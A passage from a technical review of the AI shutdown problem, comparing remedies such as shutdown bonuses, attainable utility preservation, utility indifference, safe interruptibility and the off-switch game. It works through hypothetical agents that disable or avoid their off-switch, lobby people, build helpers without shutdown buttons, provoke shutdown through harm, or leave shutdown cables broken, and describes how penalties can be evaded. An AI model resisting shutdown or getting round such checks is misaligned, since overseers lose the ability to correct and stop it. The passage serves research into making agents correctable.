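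*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves both failures for a more general agent that acts, sees whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. The agent will give up some of its normal utility to make a press less likely if shutdown is worth too little, or more likely if shutdown is worth too much. Soares and colleagues consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

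The safe range depends on how costly it is to resist. For a general discount factor γ and probability p of a request, and an agent that cannot refuse, the bonus stops the detour when

b > 1 − (1 − γ)/p.

With p = 0.5, the minimum value of b rises from 0.8 at γ = 0.9 to 0.98 at γ = 0.99 and 0.998 at γ = 0.999. If pressing the button took no time, b would have to be at least 1. If provoking a request also took no time, b would have to be exactly 1. Soares and colleagues likewise observe that the reward for shutdown has to be closer to the value of carrying on as manipulation becomes easier. A more capable agent will presumably find it easier to manipulate people, so the bonus has to be set most precisely for the agents that worry designers most.

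A fixed bonus can also stop working when the agent's prospects change. Suppose b is 0.9, which works when the target is worth 1 and the agent cannot refuse. If the agent learns that the target is worth 3, the detour is worth 2.43 and accepting requests is worth only 1.76, so it presses the button. If the target turns out to be worth 0.5, provoking a request is worth 0.73 and going directly to the target is worth 0.63, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. The bonus has to change with the agent's prospects, which the designers may not know when they build the agent.

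### Tests for a remedy

Soares and colleagues combined an agent's normal goal with a separate goal of shutting down safely, and set five requirements for the result.

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
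5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

None of the methods they examined met all five. Researchers still use the list, and Nayebi (2026) restates it as a definition of corrigibility.

The third requirement is the most disputed. Thorstad leaves it out of his version of the problem because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes building agents that want to shut down, arguing that an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of harming people. It treats manipulation as a less serious danger than Soares and colleagues do. The requirement is still a useful default for an agent with a task, which it won't finish if it keeps provoking shutdowns.

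*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a stronger form of the fifth requirement, in which the agent's preferences between tasks must not depend on its preferences about shutdown, or vice versa. A remedy could nominally meet Soares and colleagues' requirement and still fail this one, for example if it makes the agent choose tasks by how they affect the chance of a shutdown request.

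The fourth and fifth requirements are also in tension. Making sure that a new agent obeys shutdown commands takes time and effort that could go into the task. Soares and colleagues do not think an agent should ensure this "at all costs", because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Soares and colleagues object to lists of penalties for much the same reason as Hudson: an agent that still gains from resisting has a reason to look for ways of resisting that the list leaves out. They compare adding penalties to installing a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. The comparison is a little unfair in a small MDP, where designers can list every way of resisting and make complying optimal by penalizing each one enough.

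A remedy must also be computable from information the designers have or the agent can learn, including what counts as shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask how an agent should shut down when it has begun constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but first taking apart what it has built might keep parts of the agent running for days.

Together, these considerations give six tests. The table applies them to the bonus in the corridor.

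| Test | Result for a bonus of b |
|---|---|
| No incentive to prevent shutdown, including by refusing | Needs b of at least 1 if resisting takes no time, and above 0.8 if the only way to resist is the one-step detour |
| No incentive to cause shutdown | Needs b of at most 1 if provoking a request takes no time, and at most 1.25 if it takes one step |
| Little lost performance | Passes while the agent goes straight to the target |
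| No need to list every way of resisting | Passes, because the bonus refers only to shutdown |
| Computable | Needs the value of carrying on, which changes as the agent learns |
| Passed on to agents it creates | Fails, because the agent gets the bonus even if a copy without a shutdown button carries on |

These tests are about incentives. Hudson points out that an agent that accepts every change to its goal could still do serious damage before anyone makes a request, or block shutdown by accident while doing something else. He suggests combining corrigibility with an incentive to act conservatively. His definition of corrigibility may also be stricter than some applications need, since it requires the agent to accept any new goal at any time.

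## Subtracting a penalty for gaining or losing power

Designers can subtract from the reward a penalty for any action that changes how much the agent could achieve, rather than penalising particular actions. They compute this penalty from the environment, so it still applies if someone moves the corridor's button to another square. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed one such penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in *Conservative Agency*.

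The method was meant to guard against mistakes in reward functions generally. Designers can correct a faulty reward, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already broken something it needs to score well on the right one. Nobody knows the right reward in advance, so the agent instead preserves its ability to score well on other rewards. The method relies on its abilities on different rewards rising and falling together. For example, a factory robot that breaks a machine gets worse at every job involving that machine, probably including the one its designers had in mind.

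### The formula

Designers first choose some auxiliary rewards. The agent never receives these, and they serve only to measure what it could achieve, much as the reward distribution does in POWER. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. AUP replaces the task reward R with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

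The fraction divides the total change in the auxiliary values, compared with doing nothing, by their total after doing nothing. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid such a change.

The formula uses absolute differences, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so an agent that avoids a shutdown can achieve more than if it had not acted. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

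### The weight that stops the detour

To apply the formula to the corridor, we have to specify what happens to an idle agent. Suppose a request comes during the first step with probability 0.5 if the agent walks or waits, and never comes if the agent spends that step pressing the button. The agent cannot refuse a request, and none comes after the first step.

We can use a single auxiliary reward that is 1 for every step the agent is on and 0 after shutdown, as in an example by Turner and colleagues. With γ = 0.9, staying on permanently is worth 10. Doing nothing is worth 5.5, which is 1 for the present step plus 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 for the future.

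| First action | Auxiliary value | Change as a share of 5.5 | Best return after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.5 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Press the button | 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 − 0.82λ |
| Go direct | 5.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

In this example, any weight λ above 0.44 makes the detour suboptimal, whereas a bonus for accepting shutdown had to stay within a range. But the weight needed grows in proportion to the target's value, as does the fixed penalty needed at the button.

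The result depends on the assumption about idle agents. If only walking can trigger a request, as in Hudson's grid world, an idle agent stays on permanently. Doing nothing and pressing the button then both have an auxiliary value of 10, while taking the direct route has a value of 5.5. The penalty now applies to the direct route, which earns 0.45 − 0.45λ, while the detour still earns 0.81. Raising the weight λ therefore strengthens the agent's preference for the button.

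### What to compare the agent's situation with

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates two choices behind any such penalty, the baseline state used for comparison and the measure of how far the agent has departed from it.

Their own measure, relative reachability, concerns the states an agent can still get to. The reachability of state y from state x is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs at its best. If s_t is the current state and s′_t the baseline, the penalty is the average over all states s of

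max(reachability of s from s′_t − reachability of s from s_t, 0).

Earlier methods penalised an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Under that rule, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one, because either makes the starting state unreachable. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty when the agent cuts off more states. AUP generalises this by measuring the agent's ability to earn arbitrary rewards instead of its ability to reach states, and it penalises gains as well as losses.

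The choice of baseline can create new incentives. If the penalty compares the present with the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists.

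The penalty can instead compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another example, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent gets a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. It collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty.

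AUP compares each action only with doing nothing at that same step, a comparison called the stepwise baseline. The agent is therefore penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with two chances to disable an off-switch. If it does nothing at the first chance, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately has a penalty of only 1 before scaling. If the comparison were with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 10 with γ = 0.9. Their remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent stayed idle for several more steps after either acting or doing nothing, and to compare the auxiliary values at the end.

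This remedy has a gap too. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it.

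They therefore return to comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted. Side effects matter, they reason, because people may want the agent to do something else later. Their method adds a bonus for the agent's ability to complete a randomly chosen future task. It counts each task only to the extent that an idle agent could also have completed it. In a deterministic environment, the bonus for task i is proportional to

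min(Vᵢ(s_t), Vᵢ(s′_t)),

where s′_t is the state an idle agent would have reached. They prove that doing nothing is then optimal if there is no task reward, so the bonus gives the agent no reason of its own to interfere with the sushi. They have no practical method that extends this guarantee to chance events outside a simulator.

With this baseline, designers must use the task reward to prevent unwanted undoing. In the vase example, they could reward the agent at every step while the vase is intact, rather than once for the rescue. But the method does little to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. If an idle agent would have been switched off, it could complete almost no future tasks, so the bonus is close to 0 whether or not the agent disables the switch, and its choice depends on the task reward.

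### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with a side effect the agent was supposed to avoid. In three, the agent had to reach a goal without, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. In the other two, the side effects were putting back a vase it had rescued and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent did not observe this deduction. The auxiliary set contained 30 random reward functions, and λ was 0.67.

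The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome. All the agents except those in the first two rows planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP looking ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
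| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The off-switch test is the closest to Skalse's question. Unless the agent disabled the switch, the episode ended after two steps, too soon to reach the goal. The best outcome was therefore to leave the task unfinished, and AUP achieved it only with absolute differences, the right baseline and a model for looking ahead. The auxiliary rewards were random and did not refer to shutdown, but they worked because an agent that is off cannot earn any of them.

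Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test with a penalty that compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. Under both relative reachability and AUP, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when gains counted too. None of their agents disabled the switch when the baseline was the starting state. Turner and colleagues' agent did disable it with that baseline, so the result also depends on details of the implementation. Counting only losses remains common. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects.

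The future-task method did well at avoiding side effects. When a neural network estimated which tasks the agent could complete, adding a baseline reduced the average number of interferences with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. In a puzzle with three boxes that the agent could push into irreversible positions, side effects fell from 3 per episode to about 1. Krakovna and colleagues did not include an off-switch in these tests.

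### When the task itself requires power

The penalty applies to all changes in power, including those the task requires. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to 0. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ, which left the agent a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. When AUP did not look ahead, it left the off-switch alone only if λ was above 1.

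Suppose the designers of the corridor use the same weight for another task, in which the agent must charge its battery before reaching a target. The target is worth 0.81 after discounting, and charging doubles the agent's auxiliary value, so the scaled penalty is 1. A weight between 0.44 and 0.81 stops the agent from disabling the button in the corridor and still lets it charge its battery. If charging triples the auxiliary value, the scaled penalty is 2 and the agent gives up the task at any weight above 0.405, so no single weight works for both tasks.

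### SafeLife

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The paper cautioned that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for creating grey cells or removing red ones, but not for leaving green cells alone. They measured side effects by how far the final pattern of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent.

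A random reward over such large states would have been too hard to learn, so they trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each screen into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised level |
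| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 111% of the unpenalised level | 39% |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty cannot improve an optimal policy's task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agents learn faster. They also found that one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, but could not fully explain why. Raising the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

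In the main comparison, the agents worked in the same environments they had trained in. None of the tasks involved shutdown, so the experiment is evidence that AUP can limit damage in a large environment, but not that it can remove an incentive to stay on.

### Gradual gains and helpers

An agent can also gain a lot of power through steps that each have a small penalty. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step at a position of great power and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. The agent could reach that position even after waiting a step, so moving one step closer raises the auxiliary value by about 1% compared with doing nothing. Ten such steps take the agent to the position for a total penalty of about 0.1λ, compared with 0.82λ for pressing the corridor's button. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because an agent that waits a step is still only one step behind.

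This follows from a feature that Turner and colleagues consider a strength. They prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in at most k steps, the values of those states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) under any reward between 0 and 1. For k = 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Reversible actions therefore have small penalties, which is appropriate when an agent moves a crate that it can put back. But the steps towards a position of power may be just as reversible, so their penalties may also be small.

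Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the shutdown problem with Soares, objected that the agent could build a helper to hold the power instead. Suppose that in the corridor the agent is also rewarded if a helper reaches the target, and that it can build a helper with no shutdown button in one step. The helper arrives one step later, which is worth 0.81. The agent is as likely to be shut down as if it had done nothing, so its auxiliary value is still 5.5 and the penalty is 0. Building the helper therefore beats going directly to the target at every penalty weight.

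A broader set of auxiliary rewards might reveal the helper, because the agent could use the helper for other purposes. The helper could avoid this by refusing the agent's other requests, or by restraining the agent so that its abilities stay where they would have been anyway. With a stepwise baseline, the helper's later actions add no further penalty, because they happen whether or not the agent acts.

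The table applies the six tests for a translation to AUP with absolute differences, a stepwise baseline and a model for looking ahead.

| Test | Result for AUP |
|---|---|
| No incentive to prevent shutdown, including by refusing | Passes with a large enough weight if an idle agent would face the same shutdown; can fail if idleness avoids it |
| No incentive to cause shutdown | Usually passes, because a loss of ability also has a penalty |
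| Little lost performance | Fails if the task requires large changes in ability |
| No need to list every way of resisting | Passes for direct resistance, but gradual gains and helpers can escape |
| Computable | Exact only in small, known environments; otherwise requires learned estimates and a safe meaning for "doing nothing" |
| Passed on to agents it creates | Fails |

Doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the controls leads to a crash. If the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

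### Penalties for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models, for which nobody can compute optimal Q-values. Several weaker models score each proposed action, and the penalty adds up how far each model's score for that action differs from its score for a designated safe action. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, so designers choose a target rate of violations instead of a weight.

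One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labelled ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty and similar concerns. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the reward barely changed (from 54.0 to 55.5). A stricter target reduced the violation rate to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5. The method also limited how often a stronger model delivered deliberately flawed code in a software test.

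Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method for controlling the long-run rate of violations is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. This matters for shutdown because an agent that disables its off-switch once may leave no opportunity to raise the penalty's weight. The penalty also measures the scorers' concerns rather than the agent's power, so it discourages resistance to shutdown only if the scorers recognise the resistance.

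A simpler penalty also reduced performance, as such penalties usually do. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalised language-model agents for granting favours that harmed an absent team. Among the favours designed as traps, harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

### Rewarding people's power instead

Another approach is to reward the agent for the power people have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace the task reward with such a measure, so their proposal is not a translation that keeps the original task. For each person, they add up the squared probabilities of reaching each possible goal:

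X = Σ V(g)².

The person's power is log₂ X bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives the agent a reason to make people's options reliable.

Apart from an exponent that discourages trading present power for later power, the agent's reward at each step is −Σ 1/X, summed over people. If two people have 1 bit each (X = 2), the reward is −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. Taking away one person's last choice reduces that person's X to 1, so the reward becomes −(1 + 1/X), where X is now the other person's. This is below −1 however much power the other person gains.

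Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from a goal the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to coding assistants, training them to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a fair way to combine power across people and over time.

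Such a reward can still give the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off cannot help anyone. Suppose a person can choose among eight goals with the robot's help and two without it. Enabling a button that destroys the robot gives the person a ninth choice for one step, which raises the reward from −1/8 to −1/9, a gain of 0.014. If the person presses the button, the reward falls to −1/2 at every later step, a discounted loss of about 3.4 with γ = 0.9. So the robot enables the button only if it estimates that the chance of a press is below about 0.4%.

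Heitzig and Potham reach the same conclusion. They expect the robot generally to enable a pause button but not a destroy button, and to disable even the pause button if it judges that it greatly increases human power. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. They are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But the robot estimates that increase with its own model of the world, and if the model overestimates how much the robot helps, the robot will disable the pause button, which people need to correct it.

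## Changing what shutdown is worth to the agent

Designers can also change what the agent gains or loses from being shut down. A fixed bonus for accepting shutdown fails because it has to match the value of carrying on, which changes with the agent's prospects. One proposal has the agent calculate the right bonus itself. Another makes the agent unsure what people want, so that a shutdown request gives it useful information.

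### Compensation for what the agent loses

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system whose goals nobody fully understands, watched by a person ready to blow it up if it turns against people. A capable system would first take control of the detonator. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it could leave the detonator alone, which would make its plan simpler and less likely to fail.

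To produce this indifference, Armstrong ties the explosion to a chance event X and compares possible futures that share the same history up to X. Let u be the original utility, and let U₁ and U₀ be its averages over the futures with and without X. Where X does not happen, the agent's utility stays the same. Where it does, the new utility is

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The average is then U₀ either way, and Armstrong proved that the agent's decisions don't depend on the probability of X. The designers must be able to modify u, but they don't have to understand it.

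In the corridor, X is the shutdown request. Under the original reward, an agent gets nothing if it shuts down and 0.9 if it meets no request. Compensation therefore adds 0.9 when the agent accepts a request. This raises the value of going direct and accepting from 0.45 to 0.9, which is more than the detour is worth but only equal to the value of refusing.

Soares and colleagues break the tie by giving the agent a separate shutdown goal once a request arrives. Let N be its utility under the normal goal and S its utility under the shutdown goal. The agent gets N if there is no request and S + f if there is one, where

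f(a) = E[N | no request, a] − E[S | request, a].

The correction f depends on the agent's first action a, but not on what the agent does after the request. Once the request arrives, only S can affect the agent's choice, so it shuts down. The table assumes that S, measured from the start like the other returns, is 0 for shutting down and −1 for carrying on.

| Course of action | Original return | Return with compensation |
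|---|---|---|
| Go direct and accept any request | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Press the button first, then go | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Go direct and refuse any request | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The correction also changes with the reward the agent can expect. If the target turns out to be worth 3, accepting is worth 2.7 and the detour 2.43. If the target is worth 0.5, accepting is worth 0.45 and the detour 0.405. The agent has no reason to provoke a request either, because the extra step would delay the reward that the compensation is based on.

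The formula works only if there is some chance that no request comes, since otherwise E[N | no request] is undefined. Armstrong noticed a similar problem and recommended tying the method to something like the outcome of a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant.

### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Soares and colleagues proved that, until a shutdown request arrives, the compensated agent behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press its shutdown button. It therefore does its task well but does not prepare for shutdown.

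Suppose a worn cable connects the shutdown button to machinery that the agent controls. Replacing the cable lowers the agent's normal return by 0.01. If the agent doesn't replace it, the machinery will keep running after a shutdown, which scores −100 under the shutdown goal.

| First action | Normal return if no request comes | Shutdown goal's score after a request | Compensation | Total after a request |
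|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the cable | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Leave it | 0.90 | −100 | 100.90 | 0.90 |

The agent leaves the cable as it is, because the compensation rises to offset any loss measured under the shutdown goal. Soares and colleagues show that the agent will not give up even a little normal utility to make sure that new software or machinery obeys a shutdown command. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch among the aims of this line of research, so the method fails to achieve one of them.

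The agent will also accept bets with large expected losses. It would take a bet that gains 0.01 if no shutdown request comes and loses 100 if one does, even though requests come half the time.

A stranger failure occurs when the agent can make the button press depend on good or bad news. In an example by Soares and colleagues, the normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means the coin landed heads, so E[N | no request] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

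An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing damage after bad news, so that people shut it down. If people tended to shut it down after what it regarded as good news, it would have a reason to change that tendency. Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. They consider the agent's neglect of the cable harder to fix, because compensating the agent for damage is central to the method.

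### When to calculate the compensation

The coin trick depends on averaging over everything that might have happened without a shutdown request. If the agent instead calculated its compensation after seeing the coin, it would get nothing for being shut down after tails, because carrying on would also be worth nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the compensation at the moment of change. When the agent's reward switches from R to R′, it receives a one-off correction of

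C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected under the old reward R from its present position, and V(R′) is what it now expects under the new reward R′. The agent provably acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. The proof assumes that the switch comes at a fixed time, so the agent cannot prevent it.

This version can still give the agent a reason to avoid the switch if it is able to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) discusses an agent whose reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect on reaching the state with the shutdown button. Such an agent may still avoid that state. Suppose any request in the corridor delays the agent by three steps, even if it refuses. Carrying on after a request is then worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so going direct and accepting any request is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.78. The detour is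 worth 0.81, so the agent takes it and presses the button.

The paper proposes giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. This removes the reason for the detour, but it is close to Soares and colleagues' formula and may bring back the coin trick.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction is also unstable. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction from its own program, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′), which gives the agent a small reason to leave the correction in place.

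### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) illustrates the balancing problem with a simulated car factory. At each of 25 steps, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car earns a reward of 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. People press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them not to, and lobbying means building one fewer car in that step.

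A step of petrol production earns 20, and a step of electric production earns 10. Delaying the button press is therefore worth far more than the car lost to lobbying, and the agent lobbied in every simulation where lobbying had any effect. When each round of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, the button was never pressed.

Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car after the button press, in runs where each round of lobbying moved the press by 0.6 steps. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5, for an earlier one when it was 2.5, and not at all when it was 2. As with the fixed bonus, designers would have to know the balancing figure in advance. If people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the figure instead. Holtman's solution, which builds on Armstrong's work, adds a layer to the reward that makes the agent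 calculate the balancing figure at the moment of the press.

Holtman claims that agents with this layer meet all five requirements set by Soares and colleagues, including the one about new agents, and have an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proofs cover a large class of "non-hostile" worlds, which excludes worlds with forces strong enough to break the safety features. In 2020, Holtman added that later work had found an agent that provably meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like. The requirements may therefore be incomplete.

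Hudson objects that the method has problems when the agent is part of the state. But Holtman's model counts the agent, its sensors and any sub-agents among the physical processes of the world, so Hudson and Holtman seem to disagree about how much the proofs cover.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) rejects balancing as nearly impossible. It proposes instead an agent that would rather nobody pressed the button but accepts duties not to interfere and to comply. It concedes that such an agent would look for loopholes in its duties, the same weakness Soares and colleagues found in lists of penalties.

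### Interruptions during learning

The methods so far assume an agent that already knows how to plan. An agent that is still learning can also come to avoid interruptions, because they lower the rewards it experiences. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

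"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so that the agent seems to have decided to stop. The paper defines a learning algorithm as safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act in the way that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it learns action values. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a) from experience. After each step, both move their estimate towards the reward received plus γ times a value for the next state. For that value, Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

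Suppose that walking in the corridor brings the agent to a tile where one more action earns the reward of 1. Half the time, an interruption forces the agent to stop on that tile with no reward.

| Algorithm | Average value used for the tile | Learned value of going direct | Value of the detour | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Go direct |
| Sarsa | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.81 | Press the button first |

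Sarsa needs a correction at each interruption. If the agent would have taken action a in the next state s′ but an interruption forced action a′, the update has to add

αγ[Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate. Armstrong and O'Rourke derive this as a special case of their corrective reward, and in the corridor it restores the learned value to 0.9. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible either, though a simple change sometimes makes them so.

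The proof for Q-learning has several conditions:

- The interruption changes what the agent does, and the environment stays the same. If a request cut the power and ended the walk, Q-learning would also learn a value of 0.45 and press the button.
- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. This fits a pause better than a permanent shutdown.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions must sometimes fail. One schedule that works lets the agent ignore up to 10% of interruptions after 100 visits to a state and up to 1% after 10,000.
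- The guarantee holds only in the long run.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that the best policy for an agent that expects further interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible. As with compensation, the agent leaves the button alone because it ignores a fact about its future. Hudson adds that the result requires a state that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. Safe interruptibility changes the learning rule and not the reward, so it is not a reward translation.

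### The off-switch game

A compensated agent is at best indifferent to its off-switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has an incentive to keep the switch working. This agent is a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can take an action worth U to the person immediately, bypassing the off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the person decide.

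The person knows U and switches the robot off exactly when U is negative, so deferring is worth max(U, 0). In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, which gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

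| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |

The robot gains from deferring only because the person's decision is linked to U. If the switch stopped the robot at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.1 and the robot would do better to act.

The same belief changes what the agent does in the corridor. Suppose the target is worth +1 or −1 to the person with these probabilities, and the person requests a shutdown exactly when it is worth −1. Refusing requests is then worth 0.18 to the agent, pressing the button first 0.16, and accepting requests 0.54. If the cable that carries the request has broken, the agent will spend a step repairing it, because doing so is worth 0.49, which is still more than 0.18. It does this for the same reason that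 it accepts requests, whereas a compensated agent would leave the cable broken.

### When the person can be wrong

People also make mistakes. In the ±1 example, let q be the robot's probability that the action is good, with q above 1/2, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. Deferring is worth q(1 − e) − (1 − q)e = q − e, and acting is worth 2q − 1. The robot therefore defers only if

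e < 1 − q.

The robot defers only if the person is less likely to err than the robot. It tolerates an error rate of up to 40% at q = 0.6, but only up to 5% at q = 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch.

They also analyse a person who errs more often when less is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the person's errors and the robot's uncertainty. For a robot that is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the person never errs, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Learning more about people can therefore weaken a robot's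 incentive to defer, because it gains less by deferring once it is confident.

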